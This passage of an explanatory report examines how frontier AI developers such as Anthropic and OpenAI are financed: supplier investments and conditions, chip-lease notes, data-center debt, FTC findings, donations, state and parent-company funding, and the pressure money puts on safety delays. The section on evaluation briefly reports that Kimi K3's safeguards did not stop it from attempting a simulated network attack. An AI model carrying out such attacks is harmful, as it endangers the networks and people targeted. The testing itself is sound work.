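The announcement did not include figures, but Ars Technica reports that OpenAI's payments are 20 percent of its revenue. Particle News, a news summary site, puts the cap at $38 billion, OpenAI's commitment to buy Azure capacity at $250 billion, and Microsoft's stake at about 27 percent. OpenAI has sold many new shares this year, so the stake may now be smaller.

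If the 20 percent applies to all of OpenAI's revenue, its payments to Microsoft reach the cap after $190 billion of sales. OpenAI projected $840 billion of revenue for 2026 through 2030. Twenty percent of that is $168 billion, so the cap could save OpenAI as much as $130 billion. The cap would help much less if sales stayed flat at November's run-rate of $50 billion. OpenAI would then pay Microsoft $10 billion a year for almost four years before reaching the cap, whether or not it was making a profit.

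Nvidia's plans for OpenAI came closer to circular funding, in which a supplier's investment returns to it as sales. In September 2025, the two companies announced a nonbinding letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that Nvidia would put $30 billion into the funding round that reached $122 billion in March. Amazon, which also sells OpenAI cloud capacity, promised $50 billion, part of it conditional. The two suppliers accounted for about two thirds of the round.

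### Amazon's and Google's terms with Anthropic

Amazon and Google pay Anthropic in stages, and Anthropic must meet conditions to get the later payments. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the terms in the October prospectus.

Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more through December 2030. The later payments depend partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer them if Anthropic misses a target. Anthropic says it has exceeded these targets so far, but outsiders can't tell by how much because Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it published.

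Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of the same shares under an April agreement and promised up to $15 billion more. It releases this money in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones under the two companies' commercial contracts.

The agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, though each company can waive its own cap. Amazon's cap matters more because Amazon holds $6.2 billion in older, interest-free convertible notes. These can convert into 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each. Cape Fear Advisors valued those shares at $152.8 billion at the offering price. Amazon could receive only about a sixth of them at the listing without exceeding its cap. The remaining notes convert each quarter as room opens up under the cap.

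If any notes are left at maturity, Anthropic must repay them in cash, unless Amazon chooses instead to keep money it owes Anthropic under other contracts. Repayment would be a poor result for Amazon unless the value of Anthropic's shares had collapsed, since the notes are worth much more as shares.

After the listing, Amazon held 14.6 percent of Anthropic's outstanding shares, although it had not waived its 12 percent cap. The cap presumably applies to a wider count that includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue. Without the cap, Amazon would have held 23.6 percent.

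### The suppliers at Anthropic's listing

Cape Fear Advisors lists what each of the seven suppliers paid for its shares in November.

| Buyer | Paid ($ billion) | What it makes or sells |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 10.0 | Cloud capacity and AI chips |
| Nvidia | 10.0 | AI chips |
| AMD | 2.5 | AI chips |
| Broadcom | 1.0 | AI chips, which it also leases |
| Micron | 1.0 | Memory for AI chips |
| Microsoft | 1.0 | Cloud capacity |
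| TSMC Partners | 0.5 | Chips made to other companies' designs |

Suppliers had already promised much of the $26.0 billion. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google's purchase reduced its remaining commitment from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and its purchase used up half of that. Anthropic therefore received $12.5 billion early and no longer has to meet the conditions attached to it.

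Fortune (2026) reports that in late 2025 Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia committed $10 billion. Cape Fear Advisors suggests that Nvidia's November purchase also fulfilled that commitment, though neither company has confirmed this. If so, at most $3.5 billion of the $26.0 billion was new support.

### Broadcom's notes for chip rent

Anthropic has agreed to lease about $125.2 billion of computing equipment from Broadcom over five years, or about $25 billion a year. Broadcom has agreed to accept debt in place of up to $42 billion of that rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the terms. When an Anthropic subsidiary owes its quarterly rent, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note for some of it instead of paying. Anthropic cannot draw this credit as cash or spend it on anything else.

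The notes carry 9 percent interest a year, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Each quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the amount owed, so Anthropic then pays interest on the interest. The debt grows by this formula:

amount owed = rent deferred × (1 + yearly rate ÷ 4)ⁿ

Here n is the number of quarters since Anthropic issued the note. For $1 billion of deferred rent, the results are:

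| Time since the rent was due | Owed at 9% ($ billion) | Owed at 13% ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| 3 years | 1.31 | 1.47 |
| 5 years | 1.56 | 1.90 |

Anthropic would save $1 billion in cash in the first quarter and owe $560 million in interest five years later, or $900 million at the higher rate. If it used the full $42 billion limit by issuing equal notes at the end of each quarter for five years, it would owe about $52 billion at the end of that period, at 9 percent interest. This assumes that the limit applies to the rent but not the interest.

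KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that the notes can convert into Anthropic shares, so Anthropic might not have to repay them in cash. Other shareholders would then bear the cost, because their stakes would be diluted.

Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its listing, and with about $249 billion in reserves it has little reason to do so soon. The notes would be most useful if sales were lower than expected. But certain defaults would make much of the lease due at once and limit Anthropic's ability to pay it with notes, so the notes might not be available in the worst crisis. Anthropic has also had to deposit cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and may have to add more.

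The notes help Broadcom secure a customer that should be its largest buyer of computing equipment in 2027. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Broadcom was having to copy Nvidia, which uses its own finances to support chip sales. But most of Broadcom's expected growth doesn't depend on these notes. If Anthropic paid a third of its rent with them, the notes would cover about $8 billion a year, equal to 7 percent of the $115 billion of AI chip revenue that Broadcom projects for its 2027 financial year. The comparison is rough because Broadcom may not record the revenue in the same year as the rent.

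### The debt behind chips and data centers

Other companies owe much of the debt behind a developer's expansion. A special purpose vehicle, a company set up for a single transaction, borrows money to buy chips or build a data center, with the chips or building as collateral. It leases them to the developer or to a cloud company that serves the developer, and repays its lenders from the rent.

Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of this debt behind Anthropic's expansion in August 2026. The largest part was $34.5 billion that investors led by Apollo, an asset manager, agreed to lend to AI XPV Platform. This company buys racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt doesn't grow much faster than the collateral.

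The lenders fall into three groups with different risks:

| Group | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the full $34.5 billion is outstanding, and the racks sell for $15 billion. The sale repays half of the $30 billion owed to the senior lenders, and Broadcom covers the other half. The junior lenders lose all $4.5 billion unless they can recover something from Anthropic. Broadcom could instead take over the lease and find another use for the chips. Its reported maximum loss under the guarantee is $29 billion.

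The 2.75-point difference in interest between the A2 and B groups is roughly what investors charge for relying on Anthropic. This difference overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the A2 lenders also have first claim on the collateral.

In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a similar but larger deal, committing to finance the purchase of $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for lease to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom will support the equipment's resale value up to the amount owed to the lenders with the first claim.

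The deal fits Epoch AI's view that financing probably won't limit AI companies' growth in computing capacity in the near term. But lenders accepted the risk on only 13 percent of the $34.5 billion without Broadcom's help, so most of the lending relied on Broadcom's credit. The guarantees would cost Broadcom the most in a slump. If Anthropic defaulted because demand for AI had fallen, used AI chips would probably sell for little, and Broadcom would also lose money on its shares and any notes.

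The data centers have a similar arrangement, with Google as the guarantor. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings, and Anthropic will pay Fluidstack. At one site, Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent. If Fluidstack stops paying there, Google can take over the lease or make a termination payment toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

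Google's support at Lake Mariner begins only when each lease starts, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. Fluidstack's initial lease there lasts ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the chips. To keep the buildings in use for the second five years, someone will have to extend the chip lease or pay for new chips.

### Who loses if a developer cuts back

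If Anthropic used less capacity than it has reserved with the largest cloud companies, it would bear most of the cost. It must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036, about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $47.2 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. If it falls short with Amazon or Google, it generally has to pay the difference. Zinner reports that Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the problem, though it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

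SpaceX would bear more of the cost. Zinner puts Anthropic's total arrangements with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. After the initial periods end, in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic cancelled, SpaceX might have to find new customers for a large amount of computing equipment.

Some suppliers depend much more on Anthropic than others. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the average yearly value of each supply agreement with the supplier's total revenue. The yearly value was about 4 percent of revenue for Google's parent and 1.5 percent for Amazon, but 39 percent for Broadcom and the cloud company Akamai, and 63 percent for SpaceX. For Nscale, a newer data center company, it was about 23 times current revenue. If Anthropic failed to pay, Amazon could absorb the lost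 sales, but Nscale and its lenders might not.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered OpenAI, Anthropic and their three cloud partners to provide information about their partnerships. The resulting staff study, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

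The staff found that the cloud companies had consultation, control and exclusivity rights, to varying degrees. Some agreements gave the cloud partner preferential treatment, and some gave it possible influence through board seats or consultation rights. The published findings combine or anonymize confidential details, so they often don't show which company had which right.

The partnerships also gave cloud companies access to sensitive information, such as a developer's finances, customer usage and development methods. A cloud company could use this to build competing products. The staff warned that contracts and technical barriers could make it harder for developers to change suppliers.

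The agreements also required developers to spend much of their partner's investment on that partner's cloud, an arrangement the staff called "circular spending". A cloud company that gets much of its investment back as sales has less to lose if the developer fails.

The study made no finding that any company had broken the law, and most of its evidence dates from September 2024 or earlier. Commissioner Ferguson and a second commissioner dissented in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

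The partnerships have changed since then. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud company, which removes one of the clearest forms of exclusivity. Anthropic buys compute from many more suppliers, including Microsoft, SpaceX and AMD, so no single supplier controls its access. Anthropic's listing also made many of the contract terms public.

The money going back to suppliers has grown far larger than their investments. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the time of the study and added about $5 billion in 2026. Even if Amazon also pays the remaining $15 billion, its total investment of $28 billion will cover about a quarter of the $110 billion Anthropic must spend with it. The share is similar for Google. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other funders.

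Anthropic's customers already pay it more than it spends on compute, so supplier financing explains little of its current demand for compute. That financing does help support its much larger orders for later years. OpenAI's demand is harder to judge because the company spends more than twice what its customers pay and suppliers promised most of the money in its last large funding round.

### Influence without votes

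Anthropic's suppliers have little power as shareholders, because their shares normally have no votes. The shares generally gain votes only when a supplier sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The seven suppliers could put some pressure on the share price by selling the shares they bought in November, since Cape Fear Advisors found no lock-up on them, but those shares are only about 2.4 percent of the company.

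Suppliers have more leverage through their contracts. Google can withhold money if Anthropic's revenue misses a target, and a long delay to a new model could cause that. Amazon's next payment depends on Anthropic using more capacity. Broadcom can charge a higher rate during a breach, and a default could make years of rent due at once. Anthropic's prospectus warns that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financier create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect its access to compute. Google has another interest because it sells models that compete with Anthropic's.

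Zinner notes that these rights don't show that any supplier has pressured Anthropic. Suppliers also have reasons to be careful. Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum Anthropic must spend with it, so it would lose more by damaging the company than by losing the contract. Broadcom and SpaceX need Anthropic's orders. A supplier that withheld capacity it had agreed to deliver would breach its contract and could give Anthropic grounds to leave.

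Suppliers have more leverage when Anthropic negotiates something new. A supplier can refuse to expand a contract, charge more for the next one or ask for something in return for overlooking a missed target. The remaining conditional financing from Google, Amazon, AMD and Broadcom totals $69.5 billion, about what Anthropic's contracts require it to pay in the year to September 2027. Anthropic can manage without that money while its reserves are more than three times as large. If its revenue stalled and it had spent most of its reserves by 2029 or 2030, it would need its suppliers' cooperation much more, and would probably also be missing Google's revenue targets.

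## Could donors, governments or parent companies pay instead?

OpenAI ran on donations from late 2015 until 2019, when it took on investors because its leaders had concluded that donations would never cover the compute they wanted. Governments and large parent companies have far more money than donors, and some already fund frontier models.

### OpenAI on donations

OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Sam Altman first planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk, another co-founder, urged them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. OpenAI (2024) says the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The total, roughly $135 million, was about 14 percent of the announced sum.

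In early 2017, OpenAI's founders tried to estimate how much compute they would need to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. They concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year.

The lab's bills at the time were much smaller. In private notes from November 2017, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman estimated that the lab would need at most $150 million in 2018 and that more money wouldn't make it move faster just then. The founders were therefore worried mainly about future needs, although $150 million for one year was already more than donors ever gave in total.

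The notes also record what Musk said in a conversation about fundraising. He complained that he had supplied 70 percent of the cash and predicted that other donors would run from a request for $10 billion.

OpenAI had so few donors that one of them could put it in difficulty by withholding money. When the founders discussed setting up a for-profit company in late 2017, Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. He withheld his funding during the talks, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. This account comes from OpenAI, which published it during a legal dispute with Musk.

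Musk left in February 2018. That December he wrote to the remaining founders that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

In 2019, OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, some 75 times what donors gave. It created a for-profit company with capped returns for investors and announced that it would spend billions on cloud compute, staff and supercomputers. Donations to the nonprofit eventually dwindled, to $4,433 in 2024, according to Fortune (2026).

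### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a shared plan to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he told the jury, as quoted in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he couldn't control it.

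The 2017 notes partly support both accounts. They show Musk discussing how to move from a nonprofit to a company that would still be "essentially philanthropic", so he didn't insist on a pure charity. But Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. OpenAI says Brockman meant it would be deceptive to accept Musk's terms for staying a nonprofit and then convert anyway.

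On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, without deciding who was right. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk had argued that the breach wasn't complete until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its profit caps. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019.

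Musk said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested he might struggle to win the appeal, Fortune (2026) reports. His companies' separate case against OpenAI, over competition in the chatbot market, goes to trial in Texas in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

Musk and OpenAI disagree about what the founders promised one another, but by the end of 2018 both thought a frontier lab needed billions of dollars a year, and neither expected donors to provide that much.

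### How far today's donations would go

From October 2025 through September 2026, Anthropic spent $21.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, or about $60 million a day. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent roughly $10 billion, the amount OpenAI once thought would pay for AGI.

The largest nonprofit and public projects are tiny by comparison. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a Seattle nonprofit with about 200 staff, according to GeekWire, and has relied on grants and money from the estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. LawZero is a Montreal nonprofit that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 to develop safer AI systems.

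| Project | Money | Days of Anthropic's compute |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero's donations by August 2025 | Over $35 million | 0.6 |
| All donations to OpenAI | About $135 million | 2.3 |
| Five-year award to Ai2 from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia | $152 million | 2.5 |
| Canada's planned public AI supercomputer, over seven years | Up to 890 million Canadian dollars | Less than 15 |

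The LawZero figure comes from *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025), the Ai2 figure from GeekWire, and the Canadian figure from the legal news site Mondaq. None is a complete annual budget. Ai2 has other income, for example, and its award includes infrastructure as well as cash. But Ai2 would need more than 140 awards of this size to match one year of Anthropic's compute spending.

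NSF says the cost of creating powerful models has outgrown the budgets of university labs and federally funded researchers. Several projects have therefore turned to the chip company Nvidia for help. Nvidia is paying for part of Ai2's award, and LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had also donated computing resources to it.

LawZero may soon receive much more from the Canadian government, which has agreed to support it. The Logic reports that LawZero can't yet say how much it is seeking. The Gentle Light, relaying a Globe and Mail report, cites an unnamed source who put the figure at more than $100 million. That would be about three times what LawZero had raised by August 2025, but it would pay for less than two days of Anthropic's compute, even if the figure is in US dollars.

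OpenAI's nonprofit is one of the few charities rich enough to fund a frontier developer. In January 2026, OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake in the company at about $130 billion, enough for almost six years of compute at Anthropic's recent rate of spending. But that wealth is in OpenAI shares, so the nonprofit would have to sell shares to fund an independent competitor, and it would have less to spend if OpenAI fell behind.

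### What smaller budgets can do

Ai2 publishes its Olmo models along with the training data and code behind them, so outside researchers can trace a model's behavior back to how Ai2 trained it. They can't do this with a closed model, or with one whose developer releases only the weights (the numbers that training sets).

In March 2025, Ai2 released Olmo 2 32B. According to Ai2, the model beat two of OpenAI's smaller or older models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which no earlier fully open model had done. Ai2 also says it cost a third as much to train as comparable models (Ai2, 2025). In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, a researcher who worked on Olmo wrote that the work had been influential even though the models were "far from the frontier in performance". In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing center released Apertus, which is similarly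 open.

Safety research can also start small. LawZero's first $30 million was enough to fund a team that began with 15 people for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The team is developing a system without memory or goals that could estimate the probability that an AI agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. LawZero can develop the method on a small budget, but it will need much more compute to show that the method works on agents as capable as the best commercial ones.

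Evaluation is the clearest case of frontier AI work that a small public budget can pay for, because the evaluator doesn't have to train the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network cost about £65 in compute.

The British and US governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, within a week of its launch in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The institutes published these results four days before the deadline Moonshot had set itself for releasing the model's weights.

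Governments can learn a lot about frontier models without paying to build them. But an evaluator that finds a danger doesn't control the release unless the law gives it that power, and the developer still bears the cost of a delay.

### A frontier project with public money

Some proposals would have governments pay for frontier models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership in which the US government, its allies and Western AI companies would share the cost of very large computing clusters and train frontier models on them. The project would start as a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, and eventually absorb the companies' separate frontier projects.

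People often call a frontier AI project funded by several countries a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose member countries share the cost of particle accelerators. Belfield considers the F-35 fighter jet a better comparison, because frontier AI has military uses and the partners would want to keep it from rivals. Several US allies helped pay for the F-35, and their contributions affected how early they could get the aircraft and how much of the technology they could use. Belfield puts the jet's initial cost at $400 billion and notes that the program became notorious for delays and overspending.

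The case for sharing costs depends on how quickly those costs might grow. Belfield gives these ranges in 2023 dollars. The rows from GPT-5 onward are predictions made before OpenAI released that model.

| Generation | One training run | The cluster that runs it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $10,000–100,000 | $100,000–1 million |
| GPT-3 | $1–10 million | $10–100 million |
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion |
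| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion |
| GPT-8 | $100 billion–1 trillion | Over $1 trillion |

GPT-6 Astra's training run probably cost under $1 billion, slightly below the predicted range. A one-gigawatt data center costing $38 billion would fall within the range for a GPT-6 cluster. The predictions have been roughly right so far, but each later row assumes another tenfold increase. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the partnership would be much weaker if better algorithms or training methods made such clusters unnecessary.

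#### What public funding might change

Belfield argues that competition, shareholders and limited cash push companies to release models quickly, even though other people would suffer much of the harm from an accident. A government doesn't need sales to keep a project going, so it could hold back a finished model and still pay its researchers. Voters could remove the leaders responsible for a reckless decision, and if allied countries ran the project together, several elected governments would have to agree.

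On these grounds, Belfield ranks the allied partnership above both private companies and a project run by one country for legitimacy, safety, and avoiding races, conflict and misuse. A national project ranks first for security against theft, and private companies rank first only for feasibility. Belfield bases these rankings on judgment rather than measurement, and offers them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

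The partnership would still need to make a profit. Belfield expects governments to contribute limited sums and use them to attract much more from companies and large investors, as they have done with clean energy. Those investors would want a return. If the project needed their money for its next computing cluster, they could press it to release a model early, much as a private developer's shareholders might.

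Private developers have also raised more money than Belfield's cost argument suggests. Belfield described a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars as a "betting the company" investment for even the largest firms. Since then, Anthropic alone has signed contracts worth about $900 billion. A shortage of private money is therefore a weaker reason for public funding, but the worry about what private funders want in return remains.

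Taking over the companies' projects would also be expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic were much smaller when Belfield wrote. Their latest valuations total about $3 trillion, so buying them out would cost far more than building a cluster. Governments could leave the shareholders in place, but the shareholders would then keep their claims on profits.

#### Rivalry, secrecy and political control

A government may be under pressure to hurry for reasons other than profit. If a country pays for a frontier project to stay ahead of a rival, its leaders may see a four-month safety delay as helping that rival. The rival may also see the project as a threat and speed up its own. Belfield thinks an allied project would have a clearer lead over its adversaries than a national one, and so could be patient. But Kimi K3's results suggest that the lead might be modest. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts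 at the network attack, while the strongest American models succeeded in six or seven.

Secrecy is partly a safety measure, because it makes a dangerous model harder to steal. But strict controls on staff and information would also keep out journalists and independent researchers, and make it harder for employees to warn the public. Voters can't hold officials to account for a decision they never hear about, so some of the security that Belfield values would reduce accountability.

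A government that paid for a model could also decide how to use it. Belfield warns that a national project would concentrate power and that leaders could misuse it to undermine democracy. They could, for instance, use it to surveil their opponents.

Governments can exercise a lot of control without funding anything. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licenses before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski say the ostensible reason was concern about cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

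This is evidence that a government can stop a profitable product for public safety reasons, and that it can do so suddenly and with little regard for its allies. A developer would be even less able to resist if the same government also funded it.

### Can other countries build their own?

The sudden loss of access gave many governments a reason to want frontier models of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that all but a handful of states could achieve this only in part. Training costs are rising quickly, so a country that could afford one frontier model would soon have to pay much more for the next. The United States and China also control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems.

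According to Woodward and Rogoyski, most countries can't keep training frontier models, but more of them can run one under their own control. A country could download an open-weight model and run it in its own data centers, so that no foreign government could switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend negotiating guarantees of access to foreign models, sharing compute with neighbors, training and keeping skilled people, and fixing basic weaknesses in computer security.

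Canada and Germany have begun to cooperate along these lines. They already exchange ideas on computing capacity and talent, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

These measures reduce a country's dependence on foreign developers but give it little influence over how those developers make safety decisions. A country that relies on open-weight models also depends on others continuing to pay for new ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them by choice or under pressure from their government.

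### Parent companies, founders and state investors

Several frontier developers already have a funder that can keep paying for years without publicly appealing for money. The table shows who could stop the payments and whom that person would have to satisfy.

| Developer | Main source of money | Who can cut it off | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits | Alphabet's chief executive and board | Shareholders, among whom founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes |
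| Meta's AI teams | Meta's profits | Mark Zuckerberg | A board that he can replace, because he holds most of the votes |
| xAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk | SpaceX's board and shareholders, whom he can outvote |
| DeepSeek, in its early years | High-Flyer, a hedge fund | Liang Wenfeng, who founded both | High-Flyer's clients and Chinese regulators |

#### Google and Meta

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. If Google DeepMind delayed a model by three months, Google would still sell ads, and DeepMind wouldn't need investors to approve emergency funding. The parent company can also move money between businesses without explaining each decision to the public.

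An AI team's budget can also shrink for reasons unrelated to its work, such as a fall in the parent company's advertising revenue or a chief executive's decision that another business deserves the money more. And because Google uses its models in search and other products, the managers of those products may want a new model as urgently as outside customers do.

At Meta, Zuckerberg can settle such a disagreement alone. He could pay for a long delay even if most other shareholders opposed it, or refuse to pay for one they wanted. Other shareholders can sell their shares, and regulators and courts can restrain him, but they can't easily remove him. At Alphabet, the chief executive has to keep the board's confidence, and the founders have enough votes to decide most disputes about who sits on it.

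#### Founders' other businesses

SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares in February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at about $1 trillion and xAI at around $250 billion, according to Fudan University. The purchase itself brought xAI no cash, but it made xAI part of a company that earns money from rockets and satellites and has been listed on the stock market since June. SpaceX's other shareholders now bear much of any loss xAI makes.

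Musk can keep xAI going as long as SpaceX can afford it, and he can slow it down without asking an outside investor. But a founder can also use money to get his way. According to OpenAI, Musk did this in 2017 by withholding his donations during talks over who would control the lab. OpenAI could turn to Hoffman for money, but at xAI, Musk controls both the lab and its main source of funding.

DeepSeek, which became famous in early 2025 for cheap, capable open-weight models, had taken no money from the usual technology investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for the work from his hedge fund, so he could put research ahead of sales. That freedom depended on the fund's success, since clients who lose money can withdraw what remains and stop paying fees. He was also still subject to the Chinese government, which regulates both businesses.

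#### State-backed money

Chinese cities have invested in AI developers through funds they own. In early 2025, funds belonging to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu bought stakes in Zhipu. The officials who run such funds answer to superiors in the government and the Communist Party, who may care about local jobs, Chinese-made chips or national prestige as well as profit. Such a funder could tolerate years of losses, but could also withdraw its support if policy changed. Zhipu has been less dependent on any one of these funds since it listed in Hong Kong, though it now has ordinary shareholders to satisfy too.

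Gulf governments both build their own models and buy shares in American developers. Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models. MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president, so he answers to the ruling family rather than to voters.

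MGX's minority stakes don't let it run these companies. Like other shareholders, it has the most influence when a developer needs new investment, and OpenAI will need it much sooner than Anthropic.

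## How can the need for money influence a safety decision?

Shareholders with enough votes can replace directors who delay a profitable model. A developer can deny them those votes, but it will still have to pay its bills, keep its staff and compete with rivals.

### Votes and legal duties

Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can overrule the chief executive. Shareholders don't usually vote on whether to release a product, but those who want an earlier release can threaten to elect a different board. An investor can also demand a board seat, or a veto over certain decisions, as a condition of investing.

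A rule that keeps outside funders from voting can block this kind of pressure. Google and Nvidia could not vote out Anthropic's directors over a delay, because their shares normally carry no votes. The votes belong mainly to the trust and the founders, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Founders and employees own shares too, so some voters still have a financial interest in the outcome.

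Directors also have legal duties, whoever elected them. In an ordinary Delaware company, they must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. They can delay a model if they believe an accident would cost the company more than the lost sales, but a delay is harder to justify this way when the people at risk have no ties to the company. Anthropic's directors have more freedom because it is a public benefit corporation, so they must also weigh its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Even a director elected by the trust, though, has to consider what a delay would cost shareholders.

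### Pressure that needs no vote

Some of a developer's funding arrives only if it meets a target. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, Rijo reports, and about $10 billion of that is still to come. Amazon's remaining installments depend on capacity milestones. These conditions matter even if neither investor objects to a delay, because Anthropic's finance staff can work out which payment the company would miss. Non-voting shares don't remove this pressure, since the conditions are in contracts. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold after a missed revenue target.

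Fixed bills have a similar effect. Anthropic's contracts require it to pay about $17.7 billion a quarter in the year to September 2027, whether it is selling a new model or still testing it.

Employees can also push for a release, because much of their wealth is in shares. If a delay lowers the share price, they become poorer and job offers from rivals look better. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot first. Rijo reports that Anthropic takes away employees' special voting stock if they join a competitor, but that stock has no claim on profits, so losing it costs them no money.

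Employees who threaten to leave can force a board to reverse a decision it had the legal power to make. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* Staff pressure can also favor safety, since people who joined a company for its safety work may quit if it abandons that work.

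Finally, a developer may fear that a rival will take its customers. A voting rule can't remove this fear. Even trustees without shares might have it, because a developer that loses its customers also loses the means to pursue its mission. Mowshowitz, for example, reads the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus as using AI to speed up AI research, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. In November, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Rijo explains that this could trigger extra safety rules, so the progress Anthropic says it needs to stay competitive is also a reason for more caution under its policy.

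### What a delay of one quarter costs

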